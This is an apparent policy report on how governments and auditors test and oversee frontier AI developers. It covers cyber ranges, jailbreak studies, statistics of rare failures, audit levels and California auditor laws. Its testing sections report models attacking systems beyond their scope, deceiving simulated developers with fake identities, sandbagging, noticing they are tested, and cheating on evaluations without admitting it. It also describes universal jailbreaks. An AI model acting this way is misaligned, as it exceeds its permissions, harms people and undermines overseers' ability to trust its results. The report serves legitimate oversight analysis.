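No American law requires a developer to submit a model, and the order gives officials no power to refuse a release. A company that offered no access would not break any rule in the order. But The Next Web argued in August that the classified benchmark, the undisclosed thresholds and the 30-day preview together create a "de facto gating mechanism", meaning that developers need approval in practice.

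The events of June support the claim more than the framework does. OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's most advanced models were still under export controls. It could have refused, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's product without warning. A company in that position might well treat a request as an order. Anthropic had even less choice, because the government could restore the controls if the company stopped cooperating.

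But two cases do not amount to a general system of approval. Under a licensing system, an authority has to approve each model before release, whereas Fable 5 was on sale for three days before the government acted. The Google case also suggests that a developer can give the government access without accepting limits on releasing its model. These cases all came before the White House finished the framework, and because the framework's contents are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much pressure it puts on developers.

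The arrangement is therefore voluntary in law, but refusing to take part could be very risky for the developer of a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In some ways this is worse for developers than licensing, under which they would at least know what they had to prove and how to appeal. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be set out in statute, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Gottheimer and a Republican colleague introduced a bill in November that would make reviews compulsory.

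### When testing is itself a crime

In most of these cases, the government needs the developer's permission to test. In Britain, testers also needed a change in the law before they could test for one kind of harm.

Making or possessing an indecent image of a child is a crime in Britain, even if a computer generated the image. To check whether an image model can produce such material, a tester would have to prompt the model for it and see whether the safeguards block it. If they failed, the tester might have committed an offence. Developers and child protection groups therefore could not run this test without legal risk, and often learned of a failure only after someone had made and shared the images.

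In November 2025, the British government proposed to solve this problem by amending its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment lets ministers authorise bodies such as AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child abuse images, to carry out these tests under strict conditions. It also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The proposal had some urgency because, by the foundation's count, reports of AI-generated abuse material had more than doubled in a year, from 199 to 426.

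The amendment makes it legal for companies to test their models before release but doesn't require them to. The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the amendment but wanted developers to have a duty to test.

### Money and staff

Testing bodies also need enough people and computing power to use the access they get, and their resources differ widely.

| Body | Resources | Can it demand access to a model? |
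|---|---|---|
| CAISI, now CAISSI | $10 million a year | No |
| UK AISI | About eight times as much, or roughly $80 million a year | No |
| EU AI Office | A think tank's study found its projected staff and budget inadequate | Yes, since August 2026 |

The American body is the smaller of the two national institutes, although most leading developers are American. It has also had trouble keeping a director. The government appointed one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, the Associated Press reported. The head of NIST, its parent institute, was acting director in November.

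Developers work on a different scale. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on a standard AI chip, just to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. If an hour on that chip costs $1.50, which is an assumed price, the search cost

700,000 × $1.50 = $1.05 million

or about a tenth of CAISI's annual budget. CAISI could not afford many such searches a year, and it has several developers to cover.

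Companies can provide some of the resources that government testers lack. Anthropic has offered the government computing power and staff for its tests, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Company resources allow more testing, but they make the tester depend on the company it is judging, much as an auditor depends on a client's fees.

Political independence is another concern. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think a closer link could bring the centre more influence and funding. Publishing findings regularly would help settle the matter, because outsiders could see whether the centre still reported results that were awkward for the industry or the administration.

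## How much can tests show about a safeguard?

More money and independence would help government testers, but there are limits to what even a tester with full access to a model can learn. Those limits depend partly on what the test measures. In a capability test, staff switch the safeguards off and find out what the model can do. In a safeguard test, they leave the safeguards on and find out how hard an attacker must work to get past them. In a behaviour test, they give the model a task, let it act, and count how often it does something nobody authorised.

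A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of good results on the others. A model may refuse almost every request to attack a network and still attack one unprompted while working on another task.

### Capability with the safeguards off

UK AISI measures hacking skill partly through short exercises. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute has 95 of these exercises, at four levels of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level exercises on average, compared with 52.4 per cent for GPT-5.4.

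A real attack needs many steps in the right order, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. The Last Ones imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, while Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the newest and hardest, imitates a well-protected company that does sensitive research.

| Results published | Range | Model | Completed attacks |
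|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

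The May figures come from UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which describes the two older ranges as small, undefended networks that the model could access from the start. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that nobody monitored these networks, so a model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off alarms.

Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route for an attack. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the count of completed attacks and reports that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault.

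Capability tests show the least a model can do. A successful attack proves that the model can carry it out under the conditions of the test, but a failed one proves much less, because more computing or better supporting software might have changed the result. When Mythos Preview attempted the ranges in April, the AI Security Institute found that the model's performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes.

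The tests are a weaker guide to what would happen on a real network. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff to respond to an attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the testers had also turned off some Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation, and that a configuration error let the models start further inside the network than intended. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The success rate on real networks could therefore be higher or lower than in the test.

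### Resistance under attack

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the institute's main findings on safeguards. The institute's experts pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. By the time of the report, they had found one for every system they had tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden requests almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

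The effort needed to get past safeguards has changed more than the result. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, by trying to get help with biological misuse from each. An expert got past the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The newer system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

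This is real progress, but the evidence comes from two systems in one of the best-defended areas. Jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to find, even on the same model. The difficulty also varies by developer. The speaker in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* said that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break, while others' took five hours.

More capable models do not automatically have stronger safeguards. Using attacks from a public competition, the institute found that differences in general capability explained only about 10 per cent of the differences in how well models resisted them. The effort and money a developer puts into its defences seem to matter much more. A regulator therefore can't assume that a company's next model will be harder to jailbreak than its last.

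The number of hours experts need to break a safeguard is easier to interpret than a refusal rate, because it gives some idea of who could succeed. AISI expects novices to take far longer than its experts. However, the measure can quickly become outdated if attackers automate the work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

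A safeguard that eventually fails may still be worth having if it delays misuse while others prepare. UK AISI's findings suggest that open-weight models, which people can run without filters, trail the most advanced models by four to six months. Haigh therefore expects some open-weight models to have cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. On that estimate, strong safeguards on Astra might give defenders a few months to prepare.

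### Behaviour when left to act

In September 2026, UK AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack systems without permission. The model worked in a simulation, so it could not harm real software, and the testers had switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In some attempts, Astra used fake identities to deceive simulated software developers. Even after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were within scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

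Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks. The 29.2 per cent rate therefore applies to Astra with particular instructions, an automated reply and no classifiers, not to the product that customers use.

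OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the launch, describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra set off about half as many warnings of more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both findings can be true if Astra behaves better in ordinary programming work but is more likely to complete an attack when a hard task gives it a reason and an opportunity.

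### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose testers send a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all. It would be wrong to conclude that the model never fails. If it fails on 1 per cent of such requests, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 per cent. A model that fails once in every hundred requests would therefore pass this test without a single failure about one time in twenty. Statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. A quick way to calculate it is to divide three by the number of trials, provided that none of them failed.

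The true rate may be far below this bound, or even zero, but 300 trials cannot show that. The table applies the same rule to larger tests.

| Trials with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 10 million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

Developers can automate tests and run a very large number of trials, so the number required in the last row may not be the main obstacle. The harder problem is that the calculation assumes that trials are independent and that future requests will resemble those in the test, and attackers break both assumptions.

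An attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt, so the chance of success can rise with every try. For example, if the expert who found the seven-hour jailbreak had given up after six hours, the institute would have had no universal jailbreak to report for that system, although one existed. Once the expert had found it, the same technique worked on many requests. Attackers can also share a working jailbreak, so many failures may occur at once after a long period with none.

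Trials within a test can also depend on one another. If testers reword one request 300 times, they learn mostly about that request, so the 1 per cent bound does not apply to harmful requests in general.

Even a very high score leaves room for a patient attacker. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect prompt injections in an automated test, up from 96.23 per cent. These are malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page. If every attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

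1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88 per cent. An attacker who learned from the failures might need fewer attempts.

OpenAI deals with part of this problem in a separate jailbreak test, in which automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns based on the model's answers. For a given number of attacks, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is a much better measure of resistance than an average refusal rate, but it covers only the kinds of attacker that OpenAI has built.

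### Can testers trust what they observe?

A model may recognise that it is in a test and act differently. UK AISI named this as the main limitation of its September simulation. A model might behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or attack more freely because it has worked out that the targets are not real. The rate of 29.2 per cent could therefore be too high or too low.

Models can find out a lot about their surroundings. In April 2026, the institute placed an open-source agent in an isolated part of its research platform and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

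OpenAI revised the alignment section of the Astra system card six days after publishing the card. The new version warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also looks for cases where a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, but can count this reasoning only when the model writes it down.

A related problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that some models could sandbag when researchers told them to, but as of December 2025 the institute had not found a model doing so unprompted. The institute's detection methods worked less well on a larger model doing a complex task, partly because deliberate failure is hard to distinguish from a genuine mistake.

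OpenAI has since found that Astra can sandbag without its monitors detecting it, again under instruction. This weakens the evidence that Astra never sandbagged in a real evaluation, although it does not show that Astra did. If a monitor misses sandbagging that researchers have deliberately caused, the absence of a warning is not much reassurance.

Cheating can have the opposite effect and make a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating in its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat, by breaking the rules or taking a shortcut the testers did not intend. The models did not reliably admit this when asked. Testers therefore need to examine how a model reached its result as well as the final score.

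### Short tests and changing products

Time limits can also hide capabilities. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so if the testers had stopped each run after a day, they would have recorded at least half of the successful attacks as failures. Testers also need time to prepare. In an experiment in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and software around a model, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

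Outside testers often have little time and limited access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of them test saved versions of a model through an external connection, without seeing the developer's live systems. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site and could not question the model involved. One proposed remedy is longer stays inside the company.

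A model may change after it is tested. UK AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview in April, which could not complete Cooling Tower. The institute later received a newer version, which completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who relied on the first result would have underestimated the newer version, which had the same name. Customers and attackers can also add new tools after release, so a result may become outdated even if the developer does nothing.

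Testers may also have examined a different version from the one released. After the December results, OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That is a fair reason not to use the result to judge what an ordinary customer could do. But the test provides no evidence that the stricter safeguards work, because the testers had turned the safeguards off.

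Differences like this can also make a product look less safe than it is. OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public service. A tester needs to record which safeguards were on and which version of the model they tested.

### What could a law require?

Current tests are good enough to support a legal duty to test. They regularly reveal weaknesses that a developer can fix, and a company that does not test will miss many of them. To be useful, the duty would need some detail. It could require tests with the safeguards on and off, attackers who adapt, enough time and computing power for a serious attempt, and a new test after any significant change to the model or its safeguards.

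A law could also require stronger safeguards for models that pass a capability test, as company frameworks already do. But lawmakers should be more cautious about exempting a model because it failed. Based on the original April result, a rule that applied only to models able to complete Cooling Tower would not have covered Mythos Preview.

A duty to disclose results is also well supported. A percentage is hard to judge without the number of runs, the instructions, the limits on time and computing, the version of the model and the safeguards in use. Developers could publish these without explaining how an attack worked. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, notes that OpenAI's system card described independent tests in which Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks, but OpenAI left them out of its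 launch announcement. A law could require developers to put unfavourable results beside favourable ones.

With more care, a law could set a comparative bar, such as requiring a new model to resist attack at least as well as the developer's previous one, or to withstand a set number of hours of attack by experts. Models being compared would have to face the same attacks under the same conditions, and the choice of attacks could still favor the new model. One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests uses prompts that the company created to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly, and a new model could outscore them without being equally strong against new attacks. OpenAI reduces this problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it did not use in training.

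The samples would also need to be larger than many current ones. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If both models had a true success rate of 45 per cent, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons. Ten runs can show that an attack is possible, but they are too few to decide reliably which of two companies has broken the law.

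A regulator could also set a fixed pass mark, as China does with its 95 per cent refusal rate. This can exclude plainly weak safeguards if the questions stay secret and change often enough. Passing does not show that a model is safe, because a determined attacker needs only one harmful request that the model still answers.

No existing test can support a guarantee of safety, or a certificate that a model will fail less than once in a million attacks. Testers can rule out some known failures under known conditions. UK AISI says that finding kinds of failure that earlier models did not show is still "an urgent and open technical question". A law requiring proof that nobody could jailbreak a model would have barred every system the institute had tested by the end of 2025.

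## Who can check a company's safety claims from outside?

Testing a model cannot confirm some of a developer's most important safety claims, because those claims are about the company rather than the model. For example, a developer might claim to monitor every training run in which a model uses tools. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its earlier monitoring had not covered all such runs. An outside tester would probably have missed the gap, because a finished model may give the same answers whether or not anyone monitored its training.

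An auditor, who works largely from private records, has a better chance of finding it. The auditor could ask for a list of training runs, choose 60 at random and look for the monitoring records of each. If 5 per cent of all runs had no monitoring, the chance that all 60 would look fine is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or about 5 per cent. A modest sample would therefore very probably expose the gap, as long as the list was complete. If staff had left the unmonitored runs off the list, by mistake or on purpose, the sample would look perfect. To guard against this, the auditor could compare the list with records of the company's computing use, since a large run that nobody listed would still have used a lot of chips. How much an audit can establish depends on which of these records the auditor may see.

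### Four levels of assurance

In their January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more, takes less on trust and can be more confident in the conclusion.

| Level | Time needed | Main access | What the auditor can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an external connection, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Some mistakes, mostly about that system |
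| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside the main systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | More mistakes, including in the company's practices |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, with detailed logs and the authority to examine any area of concern | Subtle mistakes and some deliberate deception |
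| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and decision-making | Active attempts to deceive the auditor |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to become possible in early to mid-2026, if companies and auditors first invested in common methods and ways of protecting trade secrets. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels.

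At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach even AAL-1.

If a law required "an audit" without specifying the level, a company could buy the weakest kind and still comply. An auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 may find honest errors but is less likely to detect fraud, so a clean report at those levels does not show that the company told the truth.

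An auditor can also assess one product correctly but misjudge the safety of the company as a whole. A developer may run a well-protected public chatbot alongside an internal research model with much wider permissions. An audit of only the public chatbot would have missed the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

Audit findings can become outdated, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. At AAL-2, they also want auditors to compare statistical "signatures" of the audited and released models, to confirm that customers are getting the model the auditors examined.

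### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year will miss much of what happens between visits. One alternative is to place evaluators in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment and define it as giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, covering internal systems, staff and documents.

METR carried out the first of these assessments in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. It is encouraging that one person could find them so quickly, but also a little worrying, because the assessment covered only a small part of the company.

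The second was the six-day investigation by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. The evaluators had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also had no direct access to some relevant infrastructure data.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and described an ongoing arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, a much weaker commitment. All of these commitments are voluntary, and their value will depend on terms that the short public statements do not settle.

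Charnock and colleagues recommend terms that would make the promises easier to check:

- Evaluators examine at least three things: how the company monitors its internal agents, what limits it places on them, and whether its models are aligned.
- They can see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and the company must give a specific reason for any refusal.
- They work continuously, and investigate further after a serious incident or a major change.
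- They publish a detailed report at least every three months and keep editorial control of it.
- They can take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body.

The company would also publish its response, with a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepts. As the practice matures, Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators take particularly serious problems to a government body if the company had not dealt with them. Without that step, an embedded evaluator who found a dangerous practice could warn the board and the public but could not make anyone stop it.

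An evaluator who works beside a company's staff for a year may grow reluctant to criticise them. Rotating some of the evaluators would reduce this risk, though each new arrival would need time to learn the company's systems.

### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 also relies on outside checks. It is one page long, and its full title includes the words "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to National Law Review, it sets out four layers of control:

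1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended access to technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, the monitoring and the detection systems.
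4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both the internal team and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The design is sensible, and many banks and public companies have something similar. The first layer covers training, so the accord applies to internal activity that a rule on public release would miss. The fourth lets bad news bypass the managers responsible for a launch.

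But the accord has no legal force, and it leaves out what counts as independence, which qualifications an auditor needs, how to run an audit, and what a board must do about a serious finding. The companies do not have to publish the results. Avani Desai runs Schellman, an assessment firm that sells AI assurance services. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, even though her firm could gain from stricter accreditation.

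On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories to set dates. Reuters reported the White House's account of what the companies agreed.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance |

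The accord's deadlines make it easier to monitor. By January, anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. However, the deadline for choosing an auditor is a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so a company could hire a firm before deciding which standards the firm should apply. The companies will also set those standards themselves.

The accord allows that lawmakers might turn its steps into law "over time". *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, takes this to mean that the accord does not support immediate legislation. The firm also warns that the companies' promise to meet regularly and establish standards may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

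### California's two laws on auditors

California has begun to regulate the auditors through two laws, S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405, which passed on 9 September 2026. Neither requires developers to be audited, unlike the Illinois law, which requires an audit every year from 2028.

Under S.B. 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify for official recognition as an "independent verification organization". According to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether the auditor has enough technical experts, can assess the risks of a working AI system, and is not controlled by the company it assesses. The company may pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an auditor or ending its designation, for example over a conflict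 of interest or poor cybersecurity.

Each designated organisation must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, governance and funding. The law does not require it to hand over its findings about particular companies.

The bill changed a great deal before it became law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis of an early version, describes a plan to protect an AI product from civil lawsuits if a private body had certified it. That would have given companies equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier. By July 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the bill was about a state commission on AI standards and safety. The final law has neither the commission nor the immunity. In a lawsuit over harm, a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence, but it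 does not decide the case. This is a better balance, although it gives companies less reason to pay for an audit.

A.B. 1405 is closer to a licence for auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency. An audit is covered if it assesses internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its S.B. 53 safety framework would probably count, but a purely voluntary audit under the White House accord might not.

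The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains several rules on independence:

- An auditor may not have a financial or other interest that would be likely to affect its judgement, though a reasonable fee is allowed.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a monitoring system it designed for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the matter under audit.
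- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the client during the audit.

The last rule is weaker than in earlier drafts, which banned auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, an auditor could finish a favourable report and start work for the developer days later. The prospect of a well-paid job could influence a report as much as a bribe could, and that influence would be much harder to prove.

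The auditor must give the client a signed report that covers the results, any weaknesses, possible remedies, and whether the client followed its own safety rules. The report must also disclose any important gaps in the auditor's access, so a reader could see if the company had withheld its training logs, for example. But the law doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the client, so it may not reach anyone else.

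Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the law. Licensed accountants can meet many of the duties by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under all these arrangements, the company can choose its auditor, pay it and decline to hire it again, which rewards leniency.

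Suppose, using invented numbers, that an audit firm earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. A critical report adds a 50 per cent chance of losing the contract, which costs the firm $2.5 million on average. A lenient report costs it nothing unless someone finds out, in which case it loses its accreditation and $20 million of other work. If the firm cares only about money, it will be honest only if the chance of discovery is greater than

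$2.5 million ÷ $20 million = 12.5 per cent.

If nobody repeats an auditor's work, the chance of discovering a bad audit may be close to zero. Many auditors care about more than money, but a system that relies on this will work worst with firms that care mainly about money.

There is good experimental evidence on this problem from factories in western India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants, and randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four changes:

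- The plant could not choose its auditor, who came by random assignment.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, many reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that about 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, while independent measurements found that 59 per cent did. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Plants in the new system cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

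The trial is strong evidence that false reports can become routine when companies choose and pay their own auditors, and that better incentives can largely correct this. It does not show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced them together.

The table compares the Indian systems with the American ones.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who must receive the report |
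|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator |
| Gujarat, trial system | Random assignment | A central fund | The regulator |
| White House accord | The company | Not specified, but probably the company | A committee of the company's board |
| California's A.B. 1405 | The company | The company, at a reasonable rate | The company |
| California's S.B. 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | The company, but not according to the result | Not specified |

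On all three points, the American arrangements are closer to Gujarat's old system than to the trial, and in one respect they are weaker than the old system, because no regulator has to receive the report. This does not mean most AI audits will be false. An organisation such as METR has a reputation to protect, and OpenAI gets far more public attention than a typical factory in Gujarat.

The trial's design would only partly work for AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but two competent AI auditors could read the same records and disagree about whether a safeguard was "adequate". Repeat checks would work best for factual claims, such as whether a filter was on or whether a training run had monitoring records. A.B. 1405 would make such checks possible in California by requiring auditors to keep the evidence for their results for ten years,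 but the agency can investigate only if someone reports a violation. A few random checks each year would make dishonesty riskier.

Random assignment is harder to copy because Gujarat had hundreds of plants, whereas there are only a few leading AI developers and few firms able to audit them. An AI auditor may need months to understand a company's systems, so changing auditors often would waste much of that knowledge. A regulator could choose from a short list of qualified firms and appoint one for a fixed term of several years. The company could object to a conflict of interest but could not dismiss the auditor over an unwelcome finding.

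The central fund is the easiest part to transfer. Developers could pay fees to a public body, which would use them to pay the auditors. This would not need new science or many more auditors.

The Gujarat regulator could also act against a plant that broke the limits, so accurate readings could lead to enforcement. Under the White House accord, an honest auditor's report goes to a board, but the accord doesn't legally require the board to act on it. Better auditors would improve the information, but someone with authority would still have to act on it.

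### Should the auditors be private?

A government could avoid the problem of fees by doing the audits itself. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with new kinds of model. They also think spreading the work across institutions prevents any one of them from having too much power over AI. Public authorities would set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent or misleading work.

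CAISI's small budget and repeated changes of leadership support the concern about capacity. Private auditors reduce the number of government specialists needed, but a public authority still needs enough expertise of its own to recognise a poor audit.

### Confidentiality and security

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors can see and publish. An auditor with access to model weights, training methods or security plans could leak them or become a target for someone who wants to steal them. Auditors working on site may also come across sensitive information unrelated to the assessment.

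On-site evaluation can be more secure than remote evaluation because the company does not have to send its most sensitive material anywhere. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators beforehand, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated operations, and restricting what they can take off site. A company could show especially sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under similar controls.

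Publishing a detailed account of how to get round a company's monitoring would help attackers, at least until staff fixed the problem. Charnock and colleagues would therefore let the developer remove sensitive details before publication, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The evaluator would tell readers whether the missing details affected the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public could receive a summary.

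These safeguards address most of the reasons for secrecy. The accord also allows the whole result to be kept from the public, which they do not justify. A company can disclose who audited it, at what level of assurance, for how long and with what overall conclusion, without revealing anything useful to a thief.

Developers may also fear that an auditor's discoveries will lead to lawsuits. Clear rules on publication and court-ordered disclosure can reduce this risk. But a company that has behaved badly will always have some reason to keep auditors out, which is an argument for making access a legal duty.

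### Are there enough auditors?

There are probably too few qualified auditors for a demanding system to begin immediately. A full audit needs people who understand AI testing, cybersecurity and corporate governance, and few organisations have expertise in all three. Brundage and colleagues list expanding the profession among their most urgent challenges, and suggest that organisations with different skills work together on an audit.

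If continuous assessment of the three areas that Charnock and colleagues recommend needed two full-time evaluators per area, each company would need six people, and the accord's six signatories would need 36 in total. Although small for a profession, that number is large for a field whose first embedded assessment consisted of one person working for three weeks. This rough estimate also leaves out the security specialists and accountants that a wider audit would require.

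Stricter independence rules make the shortage of auditors worse. The people who best understand a developer's systems have often worked there recently, and A.B. 1405 bars many of them from auditing that company for a year. The rule is still worth having, because an auditor who was recently responsible for a safeguard would have trouble judging it fairly.

Large accounting firms could supply more staff. They have long handled confidential records and managed conflicts of interest, but they would need to hire or borrow technical experts. Otherwise they might check that a company had the right documents without noticing that its monitoring did not work.

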